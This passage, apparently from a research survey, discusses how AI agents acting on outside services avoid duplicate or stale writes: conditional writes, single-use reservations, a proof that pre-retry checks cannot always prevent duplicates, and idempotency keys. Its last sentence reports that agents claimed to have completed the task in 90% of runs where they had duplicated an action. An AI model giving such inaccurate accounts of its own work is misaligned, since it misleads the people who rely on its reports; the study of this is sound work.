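A condition guard needs an atomic conditional write, which tests a condition and makes the change with nothing in between. PostgreSQL offers one and Ethereum contracts have an equivalent, but many services that agents use do not offer one. Peng and Wu note that many outside services cannot take part in a database transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues say that ordinary web services and mail servers cannot commit several actions together. If Atomix releases two emails and the second fails, it cannot recall the first.

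The proposed standard *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) would make the service responsible for part of this check. Under an optional rule, a delayed write carries a fingerprint of the earlier state, and the server rejects the write if the state no longer matches. This works like a version guard, so it would also reject some actions that are still safe.

If one service holds the approval and another makes the change, Santos-Grueiro has the first service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the second service uses up in the same step as the write. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the write can still go through, but only until the reservation expires.

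Retries require something else from the service. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose a request times out. It may be lost, or it may still be on its way, and until it arrives the agent sees the same thing in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task within time T when the request is lost must retry within that time. If the original request is only late, the agent will retry then too. Let δ be the delay before the original takes effect and λ the time a change takes to become visible. Whenever

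δ > T + λ,

the agent retries before it can see the original, and the action happens twice. The read-only checks that Mansoor and colleagues make before a retry have this limit as well, unless someone knows the longest possible delay.

Li's experiments fit the proof. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the reply was lost, since they could look up the result. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

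An idempotency key prevents duplicate writes if the service performs at most one write per key and the agent reuses the key when it retries. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, agents supplied one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When a small program attached the keys instead, the share of tasks completed exactly once rose to 99%.

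Without such support from the service, the agent's report is a poor substitute, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.
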